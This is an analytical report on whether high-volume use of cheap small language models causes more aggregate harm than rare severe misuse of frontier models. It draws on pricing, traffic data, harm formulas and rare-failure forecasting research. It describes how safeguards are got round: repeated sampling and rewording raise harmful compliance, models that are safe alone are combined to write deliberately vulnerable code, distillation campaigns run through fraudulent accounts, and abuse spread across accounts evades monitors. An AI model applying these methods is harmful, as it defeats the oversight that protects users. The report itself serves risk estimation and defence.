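# Aggregate Harm from Cheap, Fast AI Models Used at Very Large Volume

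## What cheap fast models are and what is being asked

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text. Developers sell them in tiers. The top tier is expensive and handles the hardest problems. The bottom tier consists of smaller models that answer faster, cost a small fraction as much, and do much of their work out of sight inside other companies' software. The most capable models could do the most damage in the wrong hands. Each use of a small model carries very little risk, but small models are used so often that their total harm could exceed the harm from any other source.

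### Tiers, tokens and prices

Anthropic's models, from cheapest to most expensive, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. OpenAI's names change more often. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), a June announcement, presented Sol as the flagship, Terra as the balanced everyday model and Luna as the fast, affordable one. By September OpenAI had put a model named Astra above Sol. Luna roughly replaces an older "nano" line, according to OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Luna*. In this report, the small tier means a developer's cheaper and faster models, and the frontier tier means its most capable and most expensive ones. Anthropic makes much the same distinction. Its *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5, the previous small model, places Haiku 4.5 in a "small, fast model class" and adds that it is not a frontier model.

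Businesses mostly use these models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A call is one request and its answer. Developers charge for calls by the token, a unit of text that Anthropic's *Pricing* puts at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. They charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

| Model | Developer | Tier | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
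|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | small | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | small | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | frontier | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | frontier | $8 | $40 |

The Anthropic figures come from the company's product pages, *Claude Haiku 5.5* and *Claude Fable 5.2*. Franzen (2026) reported Luna's price in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, and Astra's price is in OpenAI's November price list, *Flagship models*.

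The two companies now charge the same prices, and at both of them the frontier model costs eighty times as much as the small one. At Anthropic, at least, the gap is recent. Just before Haiku 5.5 came out in October, Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5 and Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50, a ratio of ten. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, although about 90% of earlier Haiku requests were shorter than that, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*. The new model also splits text into more tokens. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, ran the same long prompt through both versions and counted about 1.25 times as many tokens with the new one, so the price for that text fell by 87.5% rather than the headline 90%.

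### Why a small model costs less to run

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the ones in use are called active. Writing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so a model with a tenth of the active parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token. It also fits on fewer chips. The 2026 blog post *Called 10 Million Times a Day* notes that a model with 27 billion parameters can run on a single consumer graphics card.

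Short answers save money too. A model can process its input largely in parallel but must generate output one token at a time, which is a large part of why output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens in the table above. Calls to small models tend to have long inputs and short outputs. *Called 10 Million Times a Day* examined one day's traffic to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay per call. The average call took in about 1,700 tokens and returned 92. At current prices, a million calls of that size would cost about $217 on Haiku 5.5 or Luna and about $17,300 on Fable 5.2 or Astra.

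Customers who can wait pay even less. Anthropic takes 50% off requests batched for later processing, and OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests with a two-hour window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window. Developers can also save up to 90% on Haiku 5.5 through caching, which means storing a long instruction once and reusing it. Anthropic's batch and caching discounts can be combined.

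Price per token is only a loose guide to price per call, because newer small models reason at length before they answer and the customer pays for the reasoning. When Willison had Haiku 5.5 draw the same picture at its lowest and highest effort settings, the cost rose from 0.09 cents to 3.4 cents. An eighty-fold price gap also doesn't imply an eighty-fold gap in size. Franzen reported that OpenAI credited its September price cuts to better caching and more efficient running of the models, and competition presumably contributed.

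### What people use them for

*Called 10 Million Times a Day* sorts the typical jobs into four kinds. A small model can triage incoming material: one popular template sends each customer-support message to GPT-4o mini, which tags its topic, mood and urgency and passes it to the right channel. A small model can extract fields, as when the finance company Ramp pulls the merchant, amount and date from receipts. It can answer yes or no on whether a larger system should run its next, more expensive step. It can work through a backlog overnight. One developer spent roughly $30 on Google's Gemini Flash to turn thousands of messy records into standardized reports. Anthropic also lists chat, voice agents, live support, and form filling and data entry in a browser.

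Spam and fraud operations involve many of the same jobs: cleaning contact lists, writing large numbers of messages (preferably all different, since filters catch duplicates), picking out promising replies, keeping conversations going and filling in web forms. The work is repetitive, tolerates mistakes and pays very little per item, which is the kind of work the small tier is for. Writing a million different 150-word emails, each from a 300-token instruction, would cost about $130 on the small tier, or $65 at Anthropic's batch rate, compared with $10,400 on the frontier tier, excluding any reasoning tokens.

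But a call that returns a category label or an invoice date doesn't send anyone a message. If most small-tier calls resemble the GPT-4o mini ones, most of the volume can't directly deceive a stranger, though a wrong label can still cause harm later. Multiplying the total number of calls by the harm of a scam email would seriously overstate the total harm.

Small models can also be capable, so any argument that relies on them being unable to do something needs a date. *Called 10 Million Times a Day* reports that GPT-4o mini usually fails when developers ask it to steer a task with many steps, which was a reasonable picture of small models in 2024. *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Haiku 4.5 scored 15.7% and Haiku 5.5 scores 72.4% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a real computer through long tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic reasoning,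 Haiku 5.5 scores 57.4% with tools, level with the 57.2% that Anthropic lists for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model of September. But Haiku 5.5 doesn't generally match larger models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of professional work at a command line, it scores 39.2%, compared with 70.6% for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's next model up.

Models from different tiers are also used together. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 as a subagent, a model that does one piece of a larger job directed by a more capable model, and it found that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. If a criminal has a frontier model plan a campaign and small models carry it out, nearly all the calls go to the small models, and it is not obvious which tier the harm should be attributed to.

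### The terms of the question

Per-call risk is the probability that a call contributes to harm, multiplied by the size of that harm. If, to use invented numbers, one call in a million helps cheat someone out of $500, the per-call risk is a twentieth of a cent. That is more than twice what the customer pays for the typical call described above.

Aggregate harm is the total harm from all calls, including harm that appears only when many calls combine. For example, ten thousand fake product reviews can make a rating system useless, even though a single one misleads hardly anyone.

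Marginal harm is the harm that would not have happened without the model. If a fraudster would have cheated the same victim with an old template, the marginal harm is zero, even though the developer's records show a model writing the message. Marginal harm also depends on whether one imagines removing a single model or all cheap models. A spammer who loses access to Haiku might switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's monitoring. Haiku's marginal harm could then be close to zero while the marginal harm of cheap models as a class remains large.

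A harm channel is a route from model use to harm, such as mass fraud or a single severe cyberattack. A channel is dominant if it causes more total marginal harm than any other over the same period. The period matters because a rare catastrophe causes no harm in most years and a great deal in one, so a count of past losses will tend to overweight frequent, small harms. The way channels are grouped also matters. If spam, fraud, errors and bad advice are combined as "the small tier" while severe misuse is split into cyberattacks, biological weapons and so on, the small tier may rank first only because of the grouping. A fair comparison sets all harm from high-volume use of small models against all harm from rare, severe misuse of capable ones.

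### Three rival answers

One answer is that small models cause more total harm because they are used so much more. Their prices are low enough that even a scheme earning a fraction of a cent per message can cover its costs, and no single call in such a scheme looks alarming enough for anyone to investigate. Some of the harm involves no criminal, since a heavily used model gives many bad answers even if only a tiny share of its users receive one. If developers also guard their small models more lightly, the risk per call may be higher than the models' modest abilities would suggest. This answer is right only if risk per call falls more slowly than volume rises between expensive models and cheap ones, and if the harm would not have happened without the cheap models. High volume alone doesn't establish either condition.

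A second answer puts severity first. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 has safeguards because someone could use its abilities for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build biological weapons. One event that does $10 billion of damage equals twenty million frauds of $500 each, and a pandemic would be far worse. When possible losses span so many orders of magnitude, the few largest can outweigh all the rest. But the whole argument depends on the probability of events that have seldom or never happened. Well-informed people's estimates of that probability could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and a change that large may reverse the ranking.

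The third answer rejects the first answer's assumption that cheap text makes much difference. Spammers and fraudsters had plenty of text before language models existed, since copying a template costs nothing. They lack a way past the filters, bank accounts that can receive stolen money, and people willing to believe them. On this view, the $130 for a million fresh emails buys something that was never scarce, and even $10,400 would not deter an operation that takes thousands of dollars from each victim. The argument is strong when applied to writing. It gets weaker as small models take on jobs that used to need paid staff, such as keeping up a conversation for weeks or working through web forms, because labor, unlike text, was scarce. It also does not apply to errors and bad advice, which involve no fraudster.

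These answers differ over four quantities that are measurable in principle. Traffic is the number of calls each tier handles. The abuse rate is the share of those calls that serve a harmful purpose, and the volume argument fails if that share is much lower on small models than on large ones. Severity is how much harm a successful misuse does, in the worst cases as well as on average. Marginal effect is how much of that harm the model added, and the third answer in effect assumes that this is close to zero for spam and fraud.

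The cost of monitoring belongs with the other four because it limits what a developer can do about any of them. A safety check that costs a hundredth of a cent adds well under 1% to the price of a typical call on a frontier model, but nearly 50% on Haiku 5.5 or Luna.

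## How small risks add up, and when they do not

Traffic, abuse rate, severity and marginal effect are the factors of a product. For each tier, let N be the number of calls in some period, p the probability that a call contributes to harm, s the average size of the harm when it occurs, and m the marginal share of that harm. The total is a sum over tiers:

total marginal harm = sum over tiers of N × p × s × m

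Here p is slightly broader than the abuse rate because it also counts accidents, such as a wrong drug dose. The severity s is a mean, so one disaster can raise it far above the typical value. The term m is a share of the losses, not of the harmful calls, so a model that adds nothing to ninety-nine small frauds but makes one enormous fraud possible has an m close to 1. The share can also be negative. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in business, defines incremental loss as the loss with the system minus the loss in a stated alternative. This difference is negative when the system prevents more harm than it causes.

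Under the same framework, each loss can be counted only once, but it is easy to double count here because one fraud usually takes many calls. If a thousand messages produce one victim who loses $500, the loss can be counted as one harmful call at $500 or as a thousand at 50 cents each. Counting a thousand calls at $500 each would inflate the total a thousandfold.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are hypothetical and show how the factors trade off. In both columns, m is set to 1.

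| | Small tier | Frontier tier |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per day | 1 billion | 50 million |
| Probability that a call is harmful | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Harmful calls per day | 10,000 | 50 |
| Mean severity | $10 | $100,000 |
| Total harm per day | $100,000 | $5 million |

The small tier has twenty times the traffic of the other tier and ten times the rate of harm per call, so it produces two hundred times as many harmful calls. It still does only a fiftieth of the damage, because each of its harmful calls is, on average, one ten-thousandth as severe. The two tiers would do equal damage if the small tier's harmful calls cost $500 each on average.

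A $500 loss is ordinary for one victim of fraud, but at that loss the small tier's severity reaches $500 per harmful call only if every such call produces a victim. If it takes a thousand messages to produce one, severity is 50 cents per call. The marginal share matters just as much. If only a tenth of the small tier's harm is marginal and all of the frontier tier's is, the break-even severity rises to $5,000. If those shares are reversed, it falls to $50.

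### What volume does to a small probability

At high volume, a harm that is nearly impossible on any one call can become nearly certain to happen at least once. If N independent calls each have probability p of a disastrous answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a billion and the model handles a billion calls a day, that chance is about 63% after one day and 99.9% after a week. A developer who tried a thousand calls before release would have had a one-in-a-million chance of seeing the problem.

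This near-certainty is important when a single occurrence does great damage. When each occurrence costs $10, the number of occurrences matters far more than whether there is at least one, and that number rises in proportion to volume, as in the table.

Harm can also come from calls that are individually harmless. In unauthorized distillation, for example, competitors train their own models on the outputs of another company's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a sample prompt that asks for careful data analysis, which nobody would think to block. Anthropic recognized the campaigns because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

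Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that two models that each seemed safe could be harmful together. One task was to write code with a deliberate security hole. A frontier model of the time and a weaker open-weight model succeeded 43% of the time together, while each succeeded about 3% of the time or less alone. Another model graded the results, so there is some doubt about the exact rates but little doubt that the gap is large.

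Someone who inspects each of these calls separately will set p in the harm formula at roughly zero every time, so the sum will also be roughly zero. The formula has to use the probability and loss for the whole campaign instead.

Later research has therefore moved from judging individual calls to tracking the users who make them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) presents a test for defenses that record a user's queries and block the user once enough evidence builds up. Abusers can spread their work over many accounts, so *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that groups related activity from different accounts. The monitor caught more campaigns than call-by-call checks did at the same rate of false alarms. Its advantage shrank as the researchers mixed in more harmless traffic.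 Their tests stopped at about a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, compared with a ratio of a hundred thousand to one in the invented small tier above.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

The formula needs a value for p, but ordinary testing can't measure a failure that happens once in ten million calls. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate how often such failures occur from small tests. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

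The paper's method relies on the fact that a model's answers are partly random. The same query can get a refusal nine hundred times and a harmful answer once. Each query therefore has what the paper calls an elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the bad behavior. Even queries that have never produced the behavior have this probability, but a test that records only pass or fail doesn't capture it.

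Suppose a developer measures that probability for a thousand test queries. Most will be tiny. The developer keeps the ten highest and converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and spreads out the tiny probabilities near zero. One in a million becomes −2.6, one in a hundred becomes −1.5, and one half becomes 0.4. The developer then plots each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fits a straight line through the ten points, and extends the line to queries rarer than any in the test.

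With invented numbers, the result might look like this. The test supplies the first two rows and the line supplies the others.

| Share of queries scoring at least this high | Score | Probability of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |

The worst query in the test would almost always get a safe answer. But among a hundred thousand queries of the same kind, the developer should expect one that gets an unsafe answer about once in fifteen tries.

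The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel shape, produces a straight line on this plot. The researchers give reasons to expect a straight line and checked that their data roughly fit one, but it remains an assumption, and the forecast beyond the range of the data depends on it.

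They use the extended line to forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among the queries, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen danger level, and the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets one reply. The last is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula with a separate p for each query.

The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the single worst query among up to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated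 the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. When the researchers used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one bad answer among up to 500,000, they were off by about twentyfold on average.

An estimate that is off by a factor of twenty is impressive for an event nobody has seen, but it is much less useful for ranking the tiers, which differ by only a factor of fifty in the invented example.

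The researchers found that the total chance of a bad answer could be high even when no individual query was likely to produce one. They also asked whether a safety tester with a fixed budget should look for dangerous queries by generating many with the small Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one case, Sonnet's queries were better, but ten times as many from Haiku found a worse failure. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, not much better than the 54% from always choosing the model that won more often. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, they were right 79% of the time.

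The method's largest forecasts extrapolated across about three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion calls takes six. Jones and colleagues also assumed that deployment would bring more queries of the same kind as the test, whereas real abusers change their queries when they fail.

Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so most of the experiments used a further shortcut. They measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's internal numbers. But harmful answers can take many other forms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this shortcut by estimating the chance of any answer that a judging model would call harmful.

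Importance sampling can estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an altered, less safe version, in which such answers are common, and then correcting for the alteration. If the original model is a thousand times less likely than the altered one to write a particular answer, that answer is given a weight of one thousandth. The technique matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. Estimating a probability of around one in ten thousand took 500 answers. The technique requires access to the model's files, so outsiders can't apply it to Haiku or Luna.

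Angell and colleagues ran brute-force tests on five small open-weight models trained to refuse harmful requests. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, without using any tricks to get around the refusals. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when only its single most likely answer was counted. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled for each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the rate rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The models' ranking also depended on the number of answers. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 answers per request, but less safe beyond that.

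Low prices make such persistence affordable. Ten thousand calls of the typical size described earlier cost about $2 on the small tier and $173 on the frontier tier. But sending a forbidden request ten thousand times is about as conspicuous as an account's activity can get. Many of the requests in the test, such as how to write a deceptive email, also have answers that are easy to find elsewhere.

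The chance of a harmful answer depended heavily on wording. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A p measured for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next person asks. Estimates across many phrasings were better. Using 30% of the reworded requests, the researchers could predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%. However, the random split put versions of the same request in both groups, which made the test easier than real deployment.

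### Where the multiplication breaks down

Even with good values for all the factors, the product could still mislead, though not always because calls aren't independent, which is the reason people give first. *R-BED* notes that expected losses add up whether or not they are independent. Dependence affects everything beyond the mean. For example, ten thousand harmful calls every day and 3.65 million on one day a year have the same daily average. The 63% figure does require independence. If a billion calls shared one flaw, so that they either all failed or all worked, and the chance of failure was one in a billion, then the chance of seeing any failure would also be one in a billion, and all billion calls would fail together.

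Real deployments lie in between, since all of a model's customers use the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, notes that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect at one provider could affect a large share of an insurer's customers at once.

Abuse can also be concentrated among a few users. In the distillation campaigns, three AI companies made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and one of the three, MiniMax, accounted for over 13 million. Ordinary use can be concentrated too. Outlook Respawn's *Study Finds AI Fiction Is Dominated by Power Users* reported that 2% of users produced over 80% of the fiction-related chats in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Where a few users make most of the harmful calls, p depends on whether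 a handful of operations are active and isn't really a property of calls. It can drop sharply when a developer shuts one down, or hardly at all if the operator has spare accounts. The distillation campaigns also show that high-volume abuse need not involve cheap models, since by Anthropic's account they targeted Claude's most distinctive abilities, such as coding and reasoning with tools.

The supply of victims also limits harm. Suppose a million people would fall for a certain scam, and messages go out at random to a population of a hundred million. The first hundred million messages reach about 63% of the susceptible people, the next hundred million reach another 23%, and the hundred million after that only 9%. The same curve that made a rare failure nearly certain at high volume also means that each further batch reaches fewer new victims. People who get fifty scam messages a day also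 stop reading them, and filters improve as they process more scams. Total harm therefore grows more slowly than the number of messages. Harms that need a critical mass, such as fake reviews, grow faster than volume, at least for a while.

Published evidence on such limits is indirect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack with a formula similar to the harm formula, multiplying the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage. When attackers gained AI, attempts per attacker was not the largest source of change in any of the nine models. The estimators cited the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure as reasons. Volume still grew in most of the models, partly because AI drew in new attackers. Simple phishing had the biggest rise in risk from the AI of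 late 2025. But the estimators for eight of the nine attack models were language models playing experts, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Scammers' costs, which determine whether extra messages are profitable, are a separate matter.

Murray and colleagues also left out the fact that defenders respond. Trout and colleagues built rough indexes of AI use and AI incidents from public data. In these indexes, use grew about nineteenfold and incidents about 3.8-fold between 2023 and 2025, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Multiplying the 2023 rate by the 2025 volume would have overestimated incidents fivefold. Total incidents still rose, so a weaker form of the volume argument holds.

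The indexes are crude because they have only three yearly data points, mix news reports with lawsuits and company enforcement figures, and don't separate small models from large ones. The only comparison within a single company is less encouraging. OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, nearly as much as messages, which grew 5.8-fold, though better detection could account for part of the growth in actions.

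### When the average severity won't settle

The factor most likely to invalidate the calculation is s. Losses are *heavy-tailed* when very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. For large losses, the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α), where α is the tail index. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies of cyber losses that put α between 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.65, a loss ten times as large is only about 4.5 times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds more than twice as much to the expected total as the step below. The sum therefore never converges, and the theoretical mean is infinite. In practice, the average recorded loss keeps jumping upward as larger losses occur.

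No real loss is infinite, and *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) states that no dataset can prove an infinite mean. One can cut the distribution off at a maximum loss, but the average then depends on the maximum chosen. With α at 0.65, raising the maximum from $1 billion to $1 trillion multiplies the average loss by about eleven, and past losses are little help in choosing the right maximum. These figures describe cyber losses in general, not losses caused by AI.

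Severity of this kind also affects how to interpret the invented example. The frontier tier's $5 million a day could come from fifty losses of $100,000 every day, or from one $18 billion event per decade with almost no losses in between. In the second case, the small tier, at $36.5 million a year, does more harm in nine years out of ten.

Waiting for more data may not improve estimates of catastrophic risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that most recorded cyberattacks come from people after money, who have reasons not to destroy the central systems of finance. An attacker who wants destruction has no such reason. The record therefore underrepresents catastrophe, and a longer record of the same attackers would have the same bias. The paper proves that if a destructive attack has probability q and causes more damage than any profit-seeker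 would, then the average loss across the worst q share of outcomes equals the catastrophic loss, whatever the profit-seekers do. The proof takes q as given and does not show how to estimate it.

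## How much traffic small models carry

The volume argument depends on how many calls each tier handles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish calls, tokens, users or revenue by tier. The best public figures come from two marketplaces and a payments company, which handle a small and unrepresentative part of the traffic. In those figures, small models are far ahead on some measures and well behind on others.

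### One day on OpenRouter

On August 13, 2026, OpenRouter handled 639.2 million calls and 11.135 trillion tokens, according to *Called 10 Million Times a Day*. The article also gives that day's numbers for four cheap models: GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B, and V4 Flash from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

| Model | Calls | Share of calls | Tokens | Share of tokens | Tokens per call |
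|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 124 million | 19.4% | 2.32 trillion | 20.8% | 18,702 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.55 million | 5.9% | 104.7 billion | 0.9% | 2,788 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.61 million | 2.8% | 31.7 billion | 0.3% | about 1,800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.20 million | 1.6% | 11.09 billion | 0.1% | 1,088 |
| All models | 639.2 million | 100% | 11.135 trillion | 100% | 17,419 |

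Together the four handled about 30% of the calls and 22% of the tokens. The three other than V4 Flash handled about 10% of the calls and 1.3% of the tokens. The 30% is a minimum for the small tier, because it leaves out Haiku, Luna and many others. The remaining 70% of calls went to those small models, to frontier models, and to the many models in between.

So a lot depends on whether V4 Flash counts as small. By price it does. It launched at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, according to *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), by the cloud company Vercel. That is close to the prices of Haiku 5.5 and Luna. But V4 Flash's work looks quite different from that of the other three models. Its average call is slightly longer than the OpenRouter average and ten times as long as a GPT-4o mini call. DeepSeek's models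 also processed 49% of the tokens that coding agents used in May on Vercel's AI Gateway, which, like OpenRouter, passes developers' calls on to many models.

The argument that most calls to small models can't directly deceive anyone still seems right for GPT-4o mini. But V4 Flash handled about two thirds of the four models' calls, and its calls are long enough for agent work.

OpenRouter's rankings page covers only the latest thirty days, so by late October it no longer showed the August figures. Cheap models have an even larger share in the October rankings. Over one week, the ten busiest models processed about 121 trillion tokens. Six of them, GPT-6 Luna and five with "Flash" in their names, processed 77% of those tokens. Claude Opus 5.5, which sits just below Fable in Anthropic's range, processed 7%. Rankings like these can change quickly. One of the six, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, was free to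 use, and its traffic had grown more than tenfold in a week.

The same page has a separate count of fairly short calls, in a bracket labeled 10K. In the week of October 19, nine named models handled about 2.5 billion of these calls and all other models handled about 2 billion. Luna and various Flash models handled 65% of the nine models' calls. The rest went to two versions of Jev, a Typesafe model that doesn't belong to any of the large developers' tiers. Opus 5.5 was seventh by tokens that week but was not on the list for short calls.

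Old small models also stay in use for a long time. GPT-4o mini came out in July 2024, and two years later it was still seventh on OpenRouter by number of calls, probably because companies had built it into working software and saw no reason to switch. A good part of small-tier traffic therefore runs on older models that the safety documents for a developer's newest small model barely cover.

### Calls, tokens, users and money

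The best measure of traffic depends on the harm. The reach of a spam campaign depends roughly on the number of calls. Tokens are a better measure of the work done by an agent that spends hours breaking into one network, and the harm from bad medical advice depends on how many people receive it. Spending also matters because it has to cover the cost of any safety checks.

A model's share of tokens can be very different from its share of spending. In July 2026, V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of all tokens on Vercel's gateway, 70% more than any other model, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Its tokens cost about a sixteenth of the average, so it accounted for only around 1% of spending. Anthropic's models processed 30% of the tokens and accounted for 65% of the spending. Anthropic had no very cheap model at the time; even Haiku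 4.5 cost about two thirds of the gateway's average price per token.

Measuring traffic by tokens gives a different result from measuring it by calls because agents use so many tokens per call. Just under a quarter of the requests on the gateway in May ended in a tool call, meaning that the model called another program, for example to run a search or edit a file. Those requests carried well over half of all tokens. A count of tokens therefore gives a lot of weight to programming and other agent work, and very little to short calls that write or sort a message.

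Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* also show the share of developer teams using each model. Between mid-August and mid-November, 15.4% of teams used Haiku 5.5, 11.6% used Luna and 9.6% used Opus 5.5. Jev was first at 19.0%, Sonnet 5.5 was second at 15.8%, and Fable was not in the top ten. Haiku 5.5 reached its share despite being unavailable for much of the period, since it came out only in October. By this measure the small tier is ahead of the frontier tier, but by far less than a factor of twenty.

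Traffic on the gateway has shifted quickly toward cheap models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 11% of tokens in April and 29% in June, when they accounted for less than 4% of spending. In July they reached 36% of tokens and almost 9% of spending. But open-weight models aren't always small. Most of July's rise in spending came from Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, two open-weight models built for long agent tasks that cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. OpenAI's numbers are clearer evidence of a move toward small models, since 85% of the volume it added on the gateway in July went to GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest model in its family.

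### What counts as small

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the largest published study of this traffic, found that small models' share of open-weight tokens fell over a year, while the shares of medium and large models rose. It examined more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025, and defined small models as those under 15 billion parameters, medium as 15 to 70 billion and large as 70 billion or more.

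That finding mostly reflects a different definition of a small model, so it conflicts less with the 2026 figures than it seems to. The size classes cover only open-weight models, because developers of closed models rarely disclose parameter counts, and so they leave out Haiku, GPT mini and Gemini Flash-Lite. The classes are also based on total parameters rather than active ones, which puts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the large class although it uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token. A customer who moved from an 8-billion-parameter model to gpt-oss-120b would appear in the study as leaving small models, even though the new model is also cheap and fast, which matters more for the volume argument than its parameter count.

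*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses test scores to rank models on both OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud by ability. At least 90% of tokens went to models well below the best available. Azure is a useful check because its customers are mostly companies with no particular reason to use a marketplace. However, the models below the frontier include middle-tier ones such as Sonnet, and the result varied by use. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people who used models for role-play or translation chose much weaker ones.

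### Whether low prices bring more use

The volume argument also assumes that low prices lead to high volume, but the evidence for this from 2025 is weaker than one might expect. Across the models in their data, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost thirteen times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and still processed about 50% more tokens. Some of the cheapest models, at 4 or 5 cents per million tokens, had several thousand times less traffic than either.

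A comparison of different models can't isolate the effect of price, because cheap models are usually worse as well as cheaper. Demirer and colleagues got closer by tracking each model as the companies hosting it changed their prices from day to day. They estimated that a 10% price cut raised a host's usage by slightly more than 10%. Some of that increase presumably came from other hosts of the same model, so the model's total usage would have grown by less. Both results describe the short run, so they would miss a company that builds a system to have a model read every customer email a year after lower prices make it affordable.

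In July 2026 Vercel's customers used 59% more tokens than in June, while the average price they paid fell by 13.6%. The whole decline came from customers choosing cheaper models, since with June's mix of models the average price would have stayed about the same. This is better evidence that traffic is shifting to cheaper models than that price cuts create new traffic.

### What businesses buy directly

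People who use marketplaces probably compare prices. Other companies mostly buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and their use looks much more expensive. Ramp, which manages corporate spending, tracks what its US business customers pay for AI. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol accounted for 45% of these customers' tokens in early September, down from a peak of 53% in August. The growth was in middle-tier models such as Terra and Sonnet rather than the smallest ones. Only 3.6% of the businesses used open-source models, and Ramp thinks even that is an overestimate.

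Among these businesses, frontier models handle close to half of the tokens, but their share of calls may be much lower. If the average frontier call were ten times as long as the average call to other models, which is roughly the ratio of the OpenRouter average to GPT-4o mini's, frontier models would handle about 8% of the calls. If the calls were equally long, as V4 Flash's long calls suggest they sometimes are, the frontier share would be 45%. Ramp doesn't publish the number of calls, so the true share could fall between these figures or outside them.

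Employers may reduce the share of traffic that goes to frontier models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that companies were setting defaults that steer employees away from these models. Employees who never change the default use the model their company chose.

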